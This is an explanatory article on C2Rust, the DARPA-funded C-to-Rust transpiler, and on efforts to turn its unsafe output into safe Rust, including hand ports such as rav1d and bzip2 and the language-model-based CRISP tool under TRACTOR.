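# C2Rust and Galois's work on translating C into Rust for DARPA

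## What is C2Rust, and how does it translate C?

C2Rust is an open-source transpiler that translates C source code into Rust. Most operating systems and much other low-level software are written in C. Rust is a newer language whose compiler can rule out the memory errors behind many security holes. Two American companies, Galois and Immunant, built C2Rust with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The Rust it produces behaves the same as the original C and is no safer. Since 2025, the two companies have worked with university partners on tools that use language models to turn this output into safe, readable Rust, as part of DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) program.

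### Memory safety and unsafe Rust

A C program manages its own memory. It allocates a block, receives a pointer (the block's address), and must free the block when it has finished with it. The pointer doesn't record how long the block is, which part of the program should free it, or whether it has already been freed. If the program writes past the end of an array (a buffer overflow), it overwrites whatever lies next in memory. If it keeps using a block after freeing it (use-after-free), it may corrupt other data now stored there. Attackers exploit both kinds of bug, and *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, a survey article by Hong and Ryu in Communications of the ACM, cites a figure that memory bugs account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's code.

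Their toy example shows how small the mistake can be. One function allocates a fraction and passes a pointer to a second function, which divides the numerator by the denominator. If a programmer adds a line to the second function that frees the fraction before returning, the program still compiles, but the first function then writes a new denominator into freed memory.

Rust gives each value one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, which lets it use the value but not free it. The compiler checks that no reference outlives the value, and that at any moment either several references can read the value or a single one can change it. The second rule prevents memory errors. For example, appending to a list may move the list to a larger block of memory, and an older reference into the list would then point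 at freed memory. In the fraction program, the second function would borrow the fraction and so could not free it. If it took ownership instead, the compiler would reject the first function's later write. The compiler often cannot determine an array index in advance, so Rust keeps the array's length and checks the index at run time.

Systems programmers sometimes have to break these rules, for instance to call a C library, and Rust provides the keyword `unsafe` for this. Code marked `unsafe` can follow a raw pointer (a bare memory address, as in C), call C functions and modify global variables. The compiler does not check that these operations are memory-safe, so the programmer is responsible for making sure they are. Code without the keyword is safe Rust. A raw pointer is Rust's direct counterpart to a C pointer, so a translator can replace C pointers with raw pointers and produce a program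 that has the same behavior and the same dangers as the original.

### Origins

Galois, of Portland, Oregon, specializes in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what software does. Immunant, of Irvine, California, describes its field as information security research and development. Its co-founder Per Larsen has a background in exploit mitigation, which tries to make bugs in C and C++ programs harder to attack without fixing them. In *C2Rust*, his slides for RustConf 2018, Larsen called such mitigations "far from perfect" and presented migration to Rust as the attractive alternative.

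Before C2Rust, Jamey Sharp, a former Galois employee, wrote an automatic C-to-Rust translator called Corrode. He started it in mid-2016, at first to see whether it could work at all, and by the end of the year had a three-month contract from Mozilla to develop it. Sharp describes what followed in *c2rust vs Corrode*. In January 2017, friends at Galois told him that the company wanted to use Corrode in a research project. The project, Robust, Assured Diversity for Software Systems, was part of a DARPA program on recovery from cyberattacks and ran under contract FA8750-15-C-0124. Several companies and the University of California, Irvine, shared its original $10 million. Galois offered Sharp 17 months of work as a subcontractor.

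Sharp did not see a contract for six months. By then he had concluded that Corrode's early design choices had led it to a dead end, and he had told Galois engineers that they should build a new tool from scratch. The contract required DARPA publication review, so an official would have to approve anything he said publicly about the work, including each upload of code to a public repository. He had heard that approval could take a month. Under these terms, he could not have kept Corrode's small community of volunteers involved. Galois also could not promise that DARPA would ever permit release of the source code. Sharp declined, and Galois and Immunant built the tool without him.

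When C2Rust appeared in 2018, Sharp wrote that it looked exactly like the rewrite he had planned. He complained that its documentation credited neither him nor the other prior work it drew on, but he still recommended C2Rust over Corrode. This is one party's account, but the project's own documents support parts of it. By 2019, C2Rust's documentation credited Corrode. The current README in Immunant's *C2Rust* repository also credits Corrode and lists the same contract number.

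By December 2026, the companies had worked on C2Rust for about nine years, with a long gap in the middle. Galois' product page, *C2Rust*, overstates this as "more than a decade". The contract number points to 2015, but according to Sharp, C-to-Rust translation became part of the project only in 2017. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public repository to April 20, 2018.

The gap in C2Rust's development began after 2019. In *C2Rust is Back*, a 2022 post for Immunant, Wingerter blamed a lack of time and funding and admitted that the code had decayed. Much of the repair involved replacing libsyntax, the internal part of the Rust compiler that C2Rust had used to build its Rust output. The compiler's developers changed libsyntax without regard for outside users, so every move to a newer compiler meant reworking the translator. Immunant replaced it with syn, an independent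 library for representing Rust code, and C2Rust could then build with an ordinary stable compiler.

In the move, C2Rust stopped carrying C comments over into the Rust and lost two features: its refactoring tool, for cleaning up translated code, and its cross-checks, which compared intermediate values of the C and Rust programs as they ran. Immunant intended the loss of comments to be temporary, but samples of output from March 2025 still have none. The refactoring tool has since returned, but it requires a compiler build from November 2022. The README now lists a second DARPA contract alongside the first, and its number suggests it dates from 2022.

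### From C file to Rust file

How a C file compiles depends on settings from the project's build system, which specify where to find shared header files, which features to turn on and which dialect of C to use. C2Rust reads these settings from a compilation database, a file named `compile_commands.json` that lists the exact compiler command for each C file. Some build systems can write this file themselves. For others, a tool such as Bear can record the commands during an ordinary build.

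The C preprocessor runs next, on the source text before it is parsed as C. It pastes in header files, replaces each macro (a named abbreviation) with its definition, and keeps or deletes sections of code according to conditions such as the operating system. C2Rust works only on the resulting code.

Clang, a widely used C compiler, then parses the text and works out the type of every expression. Galois' *C2rust*, an early description of the design, explains that the developers did not want to reimplement this step. C has many implicit conversions between kinds of number, and the types determine which ones apply and what happens when a result is too large. Clang makes all these conversions explicit in a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program. An exporter saves the tree in a compact binary format. The translator, a Rust program, reads it, builds its own typed tree and produces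 the corresponding Rust tree. The last step prints that tree as a Rust source file, normally one for each C file.

Larsen's slides show the effect on a function that allocates a buffer of `n + 1` bytes. C2Rust translates that size as `n.wrapping_add(1i32 as libc::c_ulong)`. In the original, `1` is signed and `n` is unsigned, so C silently converts the `1` to match `n`, and the Rust writes out that conversion. C2Rust uses `wrapping_add` because unsigned addition in C wraps around on overflow, whereas Rust's plain `+` can stop the program. The resulting expression is hard to read because it spells out behavior that C leaves implicit.

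C2Rust is just as cautious with pointers and loops. In C, `p[i]` means "the item `i` places from address `p`", and `i` may be negative. Because a Rust array index can't be negative, C2Rust writes `*p.offset(i as isize)`, which is raw pointer arithmetic and therefore unsafe. C2Rust also turns a C `for` loop into a Rust `while` loop, even when the loop only counts from 0 to 255. De Vries (2025) explains in *Translating bzip2 with c2rust* that C code may change the loop variable inside the loop, and that a `while` loop is correct in every case and takes no analysis to choose. Some C features need a more elaborate translation. For example, C allows an array whose length the program computes as it runs. C2Rust stores such an array in a Rust `Vec` and saves the computed sizes at the declaration, because the variables used to compute them may change later.

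A translated function typically begins `pub unsafe extern "C" fn`. The `extern "C"` part makes it follow C's conventions for passing arguments, and the marker `#[no_mangle]` keeps its name visible to C code, so the remaining C code can call the Rust version just as it called the original. The translated files also call one another through the C interface, unless the user runs an extra step that merges duplicate definitions and links the files as normal Rust modules.

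C2Rust preserves a program's mistakes along with the rest of its behavior. In a keynote, Wallach (2026), of DARPA, showed a C program that greets the user by the name given on the command line without checking that there is one. C2Rust's version also crashes when the name is missing, while a handwritten Rust version substitutes an empty string. De Vries, who used C2Rust to port the compression library bzip2, considered this fidelity a main attraction because it gave him a working library on the first day, without the new bugs that come with rewriting by hand.

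### Rebuilding loops from jumps

C has a `goto` statement, which jumps to any labeled point in the same function. Rust has only structured constructs such as loops and branches, so C2Rust replaces the jumps with these constructs using Relooper, an algorithm from Emscripten, which compiles to JavaScript, a language that also lacks `goto`. Relooper recreates high-level loops from low-level branching data, according to Emscripten's abstract for SPLASH (2011), a programming conference. Sharp had already used Relooper in Corrode.

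The source code of C2Rust 0.22.1 sets out the procedure. The translator cuts a function into basic blocks, stretches of code with no jumps inside them, and notes where control can go at the end of each. Larsen's slides contain a function that adds up the numbers from `count` down to 1, in five blocks that are deliberately out of order:

| Block | Action | Next block |
|---|---|---|
| a (start) | set `x` to 0 | d |
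| b | subtract 1 from `count` | d |
| c | return `x` | none |
| d | test whether `count` is 0 or less | c if so, otherwise e |
| e | add `count` to `x` | b |

Relooper keeps track of the blocks that it has not yet placed and of the entries, the blocks at which control may arrive next. The code for C2Rust's version applies these rules:

- If there is one entry and no unplaced block jumps to it, emit it as plain code and move on to its successors.
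- If unplaced blocks jump to every entry, make a loop. Blocks from which control can get back to an entry go inside, and the others generally come after it.
- If there are several entries and some of them have no such jump, make a branch. Blocks that only one entry can reach go into that entry's arm, and shared blocks follow.

Nothing jumps to block a, so it becomes plain code. The next entry is d, and b jumps to d, so d starts a loop. Control can return to d from e and b, so both go inside the loop. It cannot return from c, which ends the function, so c goes after the loop. Within the loop, a jump to d repeats the loop and a jump to c exits it. This leaves a test followed by two statements, which C2Rust prints without any `goto` as `while !(count <= 0i32) { x += count; count -= 1 }`.

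The translated code is often less tidy. In a C `switch` statement, one case can continue into the next. In De Vries's example, case 1 adds 10 to a value and falls through to case 2, which doubles it. Rust's `match` does not allow this, so C2Rust adds a variable, `current_block_1`. The first `match` does the addition if necessary and stores a number that identifies the block to run next. A second `match` reads that number and does the doubling. The numbers are about twenty digits long because C2Rust computes them by hashing block labels.

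Plain Relooper can produce the same clutter from a simple `while` inside an `if`. C2Rust avoids this by recording where the original C had branches and using that record to restore the nesting. Some jumps still have no neat equivalent. According to de Vries, they occur most often in code where speed matters, and the translated code cannot always run as fast as the original.

### Limits

C2Rust translates C code after preprocessing, so each run produces Rust for a single platform and configuration, even when the C source supports many. For example, one bzip2 function has a version for Unix and another for other systems, and when de Vries translated it, he got only the Unix version. Users can now target a different processor from the one C2Rust is running on by supplying the target system's headers, but Immunant warns that targeting a different operating system is harder.

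The same design also causes problems for macros. In the bzip2 function, the named constants that specify how to open a file became bare numbers. C2Rust 0.22.1 can carry over some constants, but by default it attempts only those that its developers know to work. According to a comment in its code, translating macros that take arguments "doesn't really work at all yet". *Hayroll* (Peng, Kasikci and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on that wraps C2Rust and recovers many macros and platform choices.

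Larsen's 2018 list of unsupported features still circulates, but about half of it is out of date. The table compares it with later evidence from the 0.22.1 code and from Immunant's *Releases*, the notes for versions 0.10 to 0.18.

| C feature | Larsen, 2018 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Defining functions with a variable number of arguments | not yet implemented | supported since 2019 |
| Bitfields (structure members a few bits wide) | not yet implemented | supported through a helper library |
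| `long double` (extra-precise numbers) | not yet implemented | supported since 2019 |
| Macros | not yet implemented | some constants since 2019 |
| `_Complex` (complex numbers) | not yet implemented | no support in the release notes |
| `setjmp` and `longjmp` (jumps between functions) | probably never | no support in the release notes |
| Jumps into or out of GNU statement expressions (blocks that act as values) | probably never | no support in the release notes |

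C2Rust also does not translate some special compiler functions. Optimization settings can bring these in, so Immunant advises users to remove those settings from the compilation database. The 2022 overhaul dropped support for MMX, an obsolete set of multimedia instructions for Intel-type processors.

When C2Rust cannot translate a function, it prints a warning and tries to leave the function out. A run can therefore finish with functions missing, which the programmer has to identify from the warnings and supply. Before C2Rust could define functions with a variable number of arguments, Galois kept those functions in C and linked them to the Rust code.

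## How does the unsafe output become safe Rust?

To make C2Rust's output safe, a programmer or a tool has to replace each raw pointer with a Rust type that records facts missing from a C pointer: what owns the memory, how long the array is, and what other code may change it. These facts have to be worked out from the rest of the program. Deleting the word `unsafe` usually leaves a program that does not compile, because the code still dereferences raw pointers and calls C functions.

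### When references are not enough

Some C functions have no direct equivalent in safe Rust even when all these facts are known. *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that centers lines in `fmt`, a Unix text formatter. The pointer `p1` marks where the line begins, and `p2` moves along the same line, overwriting each tab with a space. As `p2` passes over leading blanks, the function moves `p1` forward too, so that the printed line starts at the first non-blank character.

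In Rust, `p2` would have to be a mutable reference, because the function writes through it, and it would have to stay valid for the whole loop. No other reference to the line may be used during that time, but the loop also needs `p1`. A translation therefore can't both keep the function's control flow and turn every pointer into a reference.

People can still translate such code. Li and colleagues studied 33 students in a computer security course, most of them new to Rust. Each had 20 days to translate one of eight C programs, of 322 to 536 lines, into safe Rust. The students produced 31 translations that compiled, all without unsafe code. They avoided conflicts like the one in `fmt` by restructuring the program. Some dropped `p2` and used the string operations in Rust's library. Others left the original line unchanged and wrote the result into a new string, so that reading and writing no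 longer involved the same memory. Twenty-five translations dropped pointers, and 13 used copying.

Such restructuring can change what a program does. A Rust `String` holds only valid UTF-8 text, so a version of `fmt` built on it cannot process lines containing other bytes, which the C program accepts. Nearly all the students' translations differed from the original on some inputs. Some differences came from undefined behavior in the C code, but others were logic errors.

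### What makes the output unsafe

In their 2021 paper *Translating C to Safer Rust*, Emre, Schroeder and colleagues measured what keeps C2Rust's output from being safe Rust. They translated 12 open-source programs, from a 440-line URL parser to libxml2, which has about 200,000 lines of C. C2Rust marked 5,210 of the 5,292 resulting functions as `unsafe`. The keyword could have been deleted from 307 of them, because neither they nor any function they called did anything unsafe.

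The most common unsafe operation was following a raw pointer, which occurred 76,416 times. Uses of changeable global variables came second, with 9,119, and calls to external functions such as `printf` came third, with 7,489. Safe replacements for just seven C library functions would remove more than half of the external calls.

Fixing the pointers alone would make few functions safe, however, because most were unsafe for several reasons. Emre and colleagues counted a function as affected by a problem if it called another function that had that problem. By that measure, raw pointers were the only problem in 790 functions, and no other category was the only problem in more than 76. A tool would have to handle raw pointers, memory allocation, external calls and global variables to make over half of the functions safe.

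A pointer may have to stay raw because the program does arithmetic on it, passes it to an external function, or converts it to or from `void *`, C's pointer to data of unspecified type. About 77% of the 15,185 pointer declarations involved more than one such obstacle. Only 9.5% were missing just information about ownership and lifetime. Emre and colleagues built a tool for that group, which tries out references and uses the Rust compiler's error messages to work out which ones are valid. According to Li and colleagues, it could convert about 11% of raw pointers, and later work found that such techniques could not convert 79%.

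### Watching pointers at run time

Galois and Immunant tried to get further by observing what running programs do with their pointers. *Emitting Safer Rust with C2Rust* (Larsen and Westbrook, 2023) describes the method. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a given pointer can reach a given block of memory, so a static analysis that covers every possible run can often establish only that it might. The two companies therefore combined fairly simple static analysis with dynamic analysis.

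Their tool adds recording code to C2Rust's output, and the developer runs the program on example inputs. From the recordings, the tool builds a pointer derivation graph, a summary of where each pointer came from and how the program used it. It then works out which of five permissions a pointer needs at each point in the program:

- **Write:** the program changes the data at that address.
- **Unique:** the pointer is the only way to reach that data.
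- **Free:** the program will eventually free the memory through this pointer.
- **Offset-add:** the program adds to the address, for example to reach a later array element.
- **Offset-sub:** the program may subtract from the address.

Each combination of permissions corresponds to a Rust type. In the table, `T` is the type of the data, and "offset" means either kind of offset.

| Permissions needed | Rust type | What the type provides |
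|---|---|---|
| none of the five | `&T` | a shared reference for reading |
| write, unique | `&mut T` | an exclusive reference for reading and changing |
| write | `&Cell<T>` | a shared reference to a value that can be replaced |
| unique, free | `Box<T>` | ownership of a value in allocated memory |
| offset | `&[T]` | a read-only slice, which is a reference to an array together with its length |
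| write, unique, offset | `&mut [T]` | an exclusive slice for reading and changing |
| unique, free, offset | `Box<[T]>` | ownership of an allocated array |

The mapping has no type for a pointer that needs write and offset permissions but is not unique, as happens in the `fmt` function. Larsen and Westbrook considered a slice of `RefCell` values, which check borrowing at run time, but had to rule it out wherever the data must keep its C memory layout.

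Their worked example is insertion sort, which takes an array `p` and its length `n` and puts the elements in order. The table shows the parameter `p` and one access to the array at each stage.

| Stage | Parameter | Access to element `i` |
|---|---|---|
| C | `int * const p` | `p[i]` |
| C2Rust output | `p: *mut libc::c_int` | `*p.offset(i as isize)` |
| Safe Rust | `p: &mut [libc::c_int]` | `p[i as usize]` |

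The function modifies array elements and reaches them by offset, so `p` needs the write and offset permissions. Nothing else uses the array during the sort, so `p` is also unique, and the mapping gives it the type `&mut [T]`. The calling code must also change to pass a mutable reference to the array instead of a raw pointer.

Conclusions drawn from observed runs can be wrong, because the developer tries only some of the possible inputs. Suppose every recorded offset is zero or more, so the tool concludes that offsets are never negative. Another input may then produce an index of -1. If the pointer refers to the start of the array, the C program would read or overwrite whatever is in memory before the array. In the safe version, `as usize` turns -1 into a very large positive number, the index fails Rust's bounds check, and the program panics, which means it stops in a controlled way. Larsen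 and Westbrook wanted wrong guesses to cause a visible failure like this whenever possible, rather than silent corruption.

This protection can also stop a program that worked in C. If a C pointer refers to the middle of an array, an offset of -1 is valid, but the rewritten program would panic on it. Larsen and Westbrook accepted this, and their definition of a correct translation allows a well-defined C program to become a Rust program that panics.

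In 2023 the safe insertion sort was still a goal, because the tool could not yet rewrite the code automatically. The developers later added a rewriter that replaces raw pointers with safe types, and C library calls such as `malloc` with Rust equivalents. Larsen (2025) reported results for lighttpd, an open-source web server, in a May talk, *Translating C to Rust*. The module that computes MD5 hashes had become fully safe, and the module that manages buffers partly safe. He called the conversion rate low for large projects such as lighttpd as a whole, but gave no figure.

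### Is there a ceiling for rules?

Larsen concluded that rule-based methods hit a "complexity ceiling", even with hints from dynamic analysis. C programmers use many rare idioms, and adding a rule for each one does not scale. He therefore argued for using language models, the approach that Galois and Immunant now pursue under TRACTOR.

The measurements by Emre and colleagues make the ceiling plausible, since a rule that removes one problem leaves most functions unsafe for other reasons. The lighttpd result is weaker evidence because it comes from one team working mainly on one program, and Larsen and Westbrook had said in 2023 that they lacked the resources to build the best possible static analysis. A better-funded attempt might have got further, though it would still have faced functions like the one in `fmt`.

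A different rule-based approach restricts the C that the translator has to handle. *Scylla* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2026) presents a tool that translates a subset of C directly into safe Rust. The subset excludes `goto`, untyped pointers, bitfields, conversions from integers to pointers, and unions with no tag to show which kind of data they hold. A programmer first edits the C program until it fits, for example by removing conflicting pointers and adding annotations that explain the purpose of a data structure. The tool then translates the program by fixed rules. Where C code uses arithmetic to create a pointer into the middle of an array, the tool splits the array into non-overlapping slices so that Rust can allow changes through each one.

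Fromherz and Protzenko argue that this work is better done in C, because the programmers know the code and can run their existing correctness and performance tests after each change, which is much harder with unfamiliar, machine-generated Rust. They applied Scylla to parts of two cryptographic libraries (HACL* and Microsoft's SymCrypt), the core of bzip2, binary parsers, and a Microsoft implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The C needed only small changes, and the Rust ran at a similar speed. The work also exposed undefined behavior in bzip2 and FrodoKEM.

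Scylla shows that fixed rules can produce safe Rust from real software if the software mainly processes data and has a regular structure. It avoids Larsen's ceiling by leaving the many less common C idioms for the programmer to rewrite. That may be reasonable for a cryptographic library, but a program full of shared structures and untyped pointers could need extensive rewriting before translation.

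In August 2026 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, and the University of Bristol announced a three-year PhD project on translating C into Rust. Jon Seager of Canonical describes the plan in *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026). Language models, rather than rules, will translate the code, while conventional tools divide it up, check the result and help repair it. The Bristol supervisors, Wang and David, had earlier developed a translator based on ownership analysis, so the project is another move away from analysis alone. Its case studies will be two Ubuntu security components, AppArmor and snap-confine. In August the work had not yet begun.

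### Cleaning up by hand

Safe Rust versions of complete C libraries have come from running C2Rust and then rewriting its output by hand. Immunant's README states that safe, idiomatic Rust "ultimately requires manual effort". It lists eight significant ports that began with C2Rust and labels five of them "fully safe": the video decoder rav1d, the compression library libbzip2-rs, the YAML parser libyaml-safer, the Lua interpreter tsuki, and spiro.rlib, which computes curves. Of the other three, an XML parser is unfinished and two ports remain unsafe after some cleanup. Another developer made libyaml-safer from one of those two, unsafe-libyaml.

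The best-documented port is rav1d, a Rust version of the AV1 video decoder dav1d, which had about 50,000 lines of C and 250,000 lines of assembly. Immunant did the work for Prossimo, a memory safety project of the nonprofit ISRG. Crane (2024), in *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder*, explains that the team began with C2Rust because it gave them a complete, working decoder they could test after every change, and because most of them then didn't need to be experts in video formats.

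Immunant estimated that the cleanup would take seven person-months, but its three developers spent more than 20. That works out to less than 2,500 lines of C per person-month, even though they started from a working translation.

Crane found ownership and borrowing less troublesome than threads. In dav1d, several threads write to different parts of the same buffer at once. A Rust programmer would normally divide the buffer into separate slices beforehand, but AV1's access patterns are too irregular for that without redesigning the decoder. Immunant instead wrote a wrapper called `DisjointMut`, which checks in test builds that threads never access overlapping ranges in conflicting ways. This check is too slow for release, so only the bounds checks remain. If two threads did interfere in the released version, Crane expects unpredictable results at worst, because these buffers contain only simple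 values such as numbers.

The developers also struggled to match the speed of C. *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* (Crane and Sen, 2024) found that C2Rust's unmodified output was already 3.8% slower than dav1d, with bounds checks accounting for less than one percentage point of that. The finished port was about 6% slower in September 2024 and about 5% slower in May 2025. In *$20,000 rav1d AV1 Decoder Performance Bounty*, Aas (2025) offered a reward that May for closing the gap, which he considered large enough to put off potential users. The contest ended on December 31, 2025, and the closing notice does not report whether anyone succeeded.

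The bzip2 port was much smaller, and easier because the program does not use threads. Emre and colleagues counted about 5,800 lines of C in bzip2. An undated draft plan, *A rust implementation of bzip2*, allowed 15 working days for the library and five for the command-line program. In March 2025, de Vries wrote that the team had been working on the port for "the past couple of months".

Much of that time went into confirming facts that C2Rust cannot assume, for instance that an index is never negative or that a smaller integer type will not overflow. Larsen and Westbrook's safe version of an insertion sort keeps the C-style `while` loop, the number conversions and the separate length `n`. In De Vries's version of the same sort, a person has replaced the loop with a normal Rust `for` loop and removed `n`, because the slice already contains the length.

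He was very happy with the library but thought the effort on the command-line program had not been worthwhile. That program mostly opens, reads and writes files, so the team had to understand in detail how C's file functions differ from Rust's to clean it up. For such code, he recommends either leaving C2Rust's output alone or starting again in Rust.

The finished library is faster than the C original. *bzip2 crate switches from C to 100% rust* (Trifecta Tech Foundation, June 2025) gives benchmarks in which the Rust version used about 9% to 13% fewer processor cycles for compression and 4% to 9% fewer for decompression. (The foundation's own percentages are slightly higher because it divides the difference by the Rust cycle count instead of the C count.) An outside audit found one logic bug and no other significant problems.

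### What "fully safe" leaves out

Immunant uses its label loosely. Trifecta Tech Foundation acknowledges that a fast bzip2 needs some unsafe code and that reproducing the C interface needs much more.

The rav1d port still uses dav1d's assembly routines, which the Rust compiler cannot check. According to the project's README, *rav1d*, they are on by default, although users can build the decoder without them. Crane and Sen found that with the routines on, Rust code accounted for only about half of the decoding time. Some of the Rust is also unsafe. In one place, the developers left a large array partly uninitialized to save time, relying on their own reasoning that the program reads only the parts it has filled.

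Crane defends keeping the assembly by arguing that most exploitable bugs have historically been in the code that parses video files, which is now in Rust. The assembly routines mostly work on data that the parsing code has already checked. Prioritizing the parsing code is reasonable for security, but a flaw in the assembly could still corrupt memory.

A later fork, *rav1d-safe 0.5.7*, replaces most of the assembly routines with safe Rust and confines the remaining unsafe code to a small component that manages shared buffers. Its 2026 benchmarks give an idea of how much slower decoding is without the assembly. On a single thread, decoding a 4K photograph took 188 milliseconds, compared with 121 for the same decoder with the assembly switched on.

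## What are Galois and its partners building under TRACTOR?

Galois and its partners are building two tools. CRISP uses a language model to rewrite C2Rust's output as safe Rust, and CLEAR is supposed to check that the new Rust behaves like the original C. CRISP had a working translation loop by January 2026. The only public account of CLEAR appears to be a short description on Galois's website.

### The TRACTOR program

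In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach traces TRACTOR to an idea he had in December 2022 for replacing the C language. DARPA announced the program in July 2024, took proposals until November and started work in June 2025. Its announcement, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), sets the goal of automatically producing Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write. Doing this by hand would be too expensive, at $1,000 a line or $1 trillion for a billion lines, according to an industry estimate Wallach cites.

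MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the tools for DARPA. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, the laboratory's team (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) calls full automation an aspiration and expects that people will still have to make some of the decisions.

Six teams are taking part, with approaches that range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory. Besides Galois' team, they include ForCLift, a $5 million university project led from Wisconsin (Barrett-Wilt, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*); Tenjin, which Aarno Labs is building with MIT (Aarno Labs, 2025); and Intel's IDEAS (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*).

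Galois works with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Galois's project page, *CRISP & CLEAR*. Immunant lists their DARPA agreement, number HR00112590133, among the contracts that fund C2Rust, so TRACTOR also pays for work on the translator itself.

### Why combine C2Rust with a language model?

Rules alone had not scaled to large C programs, and language models are good at recognizing what a piece of code is for, which rules do badly. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password from the command line into an eight-byte buffer without checking its length. If the password is right, the program sets a flag and welcomes the user. A long enough input runs past the buffer and overwrites the flag, so a wrong password can work too. C2Rust would have reproduced the buffer, the flag and the vulnerability, but Google's Gemini,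 given a one-line request, produced a Rust program that has no buffer or flag and just compares the input with the correct password.

Models also make subtle mistakes, so Larsen proposed combining them with C2Rust and program analysis to limit those mistakes. C2Rust produces a complete working program that developers can test every later change against. Static and dynamic analysis provide facts about pointers, such as whether one is ever null in practice. The model uses these facts to propose rewrites, and tests or formal proofs determine which ones to keep.

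In Larsen's own experiments, models could untangle the numbered `current_block` variables that C2Rust uses to replace some jumps, and OpenAI's o1 could do rewrites that take hours by hand. He gave no success rates. His best-documented example is Syzygy, a research system from another group, which collects facts such as array sizes from a running C program and passes them to a language model. It turned Zopfli, a compression library of about 3,000 lines, into about 7,000 lines of safe Rust that passed its tests. Running the model took about 15 hours and cost about $2,500, and the Rust took 1.47 to 3.67 times as long to run as the C. Because Syzygy translates the C directly, its success is evidence for combining a model with analysis and tests, but little evidence for or against starting from C2Rust.

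There is a case against starting from C2Rust's output. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) reports tests of several tools on SPHINCS+, a digital-signature program that users can build in 128 configurations. Two of its files declare the same function with conflicting return types. C2Rust copied both declarations, and its output failed in all 128 configurations, as did the output of both tools that tried to make C2Rust's translation safer. Schesch and Ernst's own system, in which a language model reads the C and chooses its own strategy, detected and resolved the conflict. A hybrid that starts from C2Rust therefore needs a way to repair C2Rust's output as well as the rewrites.

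### The CRISP loop

CRISP stands for C to Rust for Idiomatic and Safe Programming. Its public repository, Galois' *TRACTOR CRISP*, had a list of implemented features in January 2026. The user imports the C source and build files, and CRISP then does the following:

1. It translates the C into unsafe Rust with Hayroll, the add-on to C2Rust that preserves many macros. If Hayroll fails, CRISP uses plain C2Rust.
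2. It looks for unsafe code in the result and stops if there is none left.
3. It asks a language model to rewrite unsafe code as safe Rust.
4. It builds the new version and runs the tests. If both succeed, it accepts the rewrite and returns to step 2.
5. If the build or a test fails, it asks the model for a repair, then builds and tests again before accepting anything.

CRISP can use an OpenAI model or any other with a compatible interface, including one running on the user's own machine. It builds and tests the code inside a Docker container, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer in case the model has written something harmful.

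The repair step probably matters a lot. Larsen reported that on CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with handwritten Rust interfaces and tests, o1 solved 15% of the tasks without repair and 37% with it. Those figures are from early 2025, and current models are much stronger, but the gap shows how often repair could fix a failed first attempt. Many of the failures were type errors, which the compiler reports precisely.

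Errors that compile are harder to catch. CRISP accepts any rewrite that passes the tests, so it will also accept a change in behavior that no test covers. Wallach notes that old C projects often lack thorough test suites, and these are the projects TRACTOR is meant for.

Galois' project page describes a more ambitious tool than the one in the repository:

| Galois' description of CRISP | Feature list, January 2026 |
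|---|---|
| symbolic program analysis guides the model and rules out bad rewrites | detection of unsafe code, but no pointer analysis |
| the output is idiomatic as well as safe | no separate step for idiomatic code |
| CLEAR checks that the Rust matches the C | the build and the tests decide |
| translation is fully automatic | the loop runs without human intervention once configured |

As listed in January, CRISP consisted of C2Rust, a language model and tests. The largest gap was pointer analysis, because Larsen's case for the hybrid relied on it. Galois may have added it since then.

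The second row matters too because code can be free of `unsafe` and still read like C, as Larsen and Westbrook's safe insertion sort does. That function would count as finished under CRISP's stopping rule.

### Why some unsafe code stays

CRISP treats library functions specially because C programs may still need to call them. C callers pass raw pointers, so the Rust functions must accept raw pointers. Schesch and Ernst found that C2SaferRust, another tool that uses a language model to clean up C2Rust's output, sometimes changed a parameter from a raw pointer to a Rust slice. This made the function safer, but existing C code could no longer link to the library.

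CRISP avoids this by splitting each such function in two. A small unsafe wrapper keeps the C signature, and a separate function does the work and can become safe. For the insertion sort, the wrapper would take the address `p` and the length `n`, combine them into a slice, and pass the slice to a safe sorting function. Building the slice is unsafe because Rust cannot check that `p` really points to `n` numbers. If a C caller passes a length that is too large, even the safe function will write past the end of the array. The protection is complete only when the callers are also in safe Rust, at which point the wrapper is unnecessary. Arvinte and Cornelius also accept unsafe wrappers as a temporary measure during migration.

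The split also makes it harder to measure safety by counting unsafe operations. Okhravi and colleagues found a translation, by a team they don't name, with a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the function. An evaluator has to read the code to tell such a wrapper from a legitimate one.

### How Hayroll keeps macros and build options

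Hayroll comes from the University of Washington, which is not on Galois' list of partners. Peng and colleagues developed it under DARPA agreement HR00112590132. That number is one below the number of Galois' agreement, which suggests that they are another of the six TRACTOR teams.

The `sinhf` function in LibmCS, a mathematics library for critical systems, is an example of what C2Rust loses by translating only preprocessed code. The function contains a line that applies only when the option `LIBMCS_FPU_DAZ` is on, and it uses the macro `FLT_UWORD_IS_FINITE` to test whether a number is finite. With the option off, C2Rust omits the line and replaces the macro with a comparison to `0x7f800000`. Hayroll keeps the line, marked so that Rust compiles it only when the option is on, and turns the macro into a Rust function with the same name.

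To preserve the options, Hayroll first reads the preprocessor directives without fixing any option as on or off, and works out the condition under which each line is active. A constraint solver then finds a valid combination of options that activates the most deeply nested line. Hayroll crosses off every line this combination covers and repeats the process until it has covered all the lines it can reach. C2Rust translates the program once for each combination, and Hayroll merges the results. LibmCS has four relevant options and so 16 possible combinations, but Hayroll needed only four translations.

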